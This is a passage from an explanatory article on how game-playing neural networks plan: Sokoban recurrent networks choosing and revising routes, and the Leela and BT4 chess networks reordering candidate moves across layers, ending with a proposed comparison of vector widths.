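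That last result is evidence against interference as the cause. The vectors had room for both routes, and the network dropped one because training had produced connections that suppress it. Those connections formed early, after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. The network may have learned to choose one route simply because a box can take only one.

The network can also compare routes without computing their lengths, because the routes grow at about the same speed and the shorter one usually connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by starting the network with two partly built routes, 13 and 7 squares long. When both had two squares left, the network chose the longer route. When the longer one had three squares left and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. This method needs no precise scores, which are the hardest thing to read from a crowded vector. But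 it works only when the first complete plan is likely to be a good one, which may not be true in chess, where the first mate a network finds may depend on a blunder by the opponent.

### One plan after another

The Sokoban networks feed their activations back into themselves at every tick, so they can also spread plans over time. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, short-term channels hold pushes up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels hold pushes about 10 to 50 steps ahead. For example, one box may have to move right from a cell, and another box may later have to move down from the same cell. The network holds the later push in a long-term channel, which the winner-takes-all mechanism doesn't affect, and transfers it to a short-term channel once the first box has moved.

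Each cell therefore has two time slots, "soon" and "later". This is a simple, coarse form of binding. If a cell had two distant pushes in different directions, both long-term channels could be active, and this mechanism would not record which push comes first.

The network can also switch from one route to another. On a large test level, it extended a route until it hit a wall. The wall produced a negative activation, which spread back along the route and weakened it until an alternative starting from an earlier turning point could replace it. To confirm the cause, Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative activations positive in cases drawn from 512 levels. This preserved the neighbouring part of the route in 85% of cases for long-term channels and 49% for short-term ones.

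A network that works this way needs room for only one route at a time, plus some trace of what has failed, so it needs more time rather than more width. When Bush and colleagues made their network wait five steps before moving, which gave it 15 extra ticks, its plans kept improving. Taufeeque and colleagues note that such networks often pause before acting even when they aren't forced to.

On boards much larger than the training boards, the network's planned routes faded after 10 to 15 squares. The original network could solve zigzag levels only up to 15 × 15 cells. Multiplying the weights that update its memory by 1.2 raised this limit to 25 × 25 without widening the network. So these plans were short because the signal was too weak to travel further, although a storage limit could have produced much the same behavior.

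Leela has no such loop and gets one pass through 15 layers for each position, but it could still take up different candidates in different layers. In one puzzle from Sandmann and colleagues, its top choice goes from a queen move to a capture, then to a check by layer 9, a rook move at layer 12 and finally the correct knight sacrifice. Across many puzzles, the ranking of moves in the middle layers has almost no correlation with the final ranking, while the probabilities stay about equally spread out. Leela seems to reorder its candidates rather than start with many and narrow them down. These rankings cover only first moves, so they don't show whether later layers are working out new lines or rescoring lines that were there from the start.

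### The missing comparison of widths

None of these chess and Sokoban studies varied the width of the vectors. Bush and colleagues came closest to comparing sizes. They examined one Sokoban network with one layer and nine ticks and another with nine layers and one tick, and found signs of planning in both. Because the two networks differ in depth and repetition, comparing them doesn't show how many numbers each cell needs.

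Work from 2026 doesn't appear to have filled the gap. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) kept a chess network's weights fixed and changed only an input that sets its playing strength. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) studied language models that write out their search while playing a board game. Their deepest line averaged only 1.78 moves, counting both players' moves. Models that considered more first moves won more often, and after accounting for that, searching deeper made no significant difference. Short lines are weak evidence of a storage limit, because these models looked only a move or two ahead even though they could keep their lines in the written text instead of a single vector.

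BT4 also does worse on longer lines. Without search, it solves 99.6% of mate-in-one, 89.0% of mate-in-three and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles. Limited storage could explain the drop, but so could the extra computation that longer lines need.

Researchers could make a first comparison without training any networks. The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied and BT4 are both public and have 15 layers, but BT4 has a width of 1,024 rather than 768. Researchers could run Cruz's test on both, using pairs of lines that share squares and pairs that don't. If room in the vectors is the problem, sharing a square should do more damage in the narrower network. BT4 also has more attention heads and plays better, so a difference between the two wouldn't prove that width caused it.
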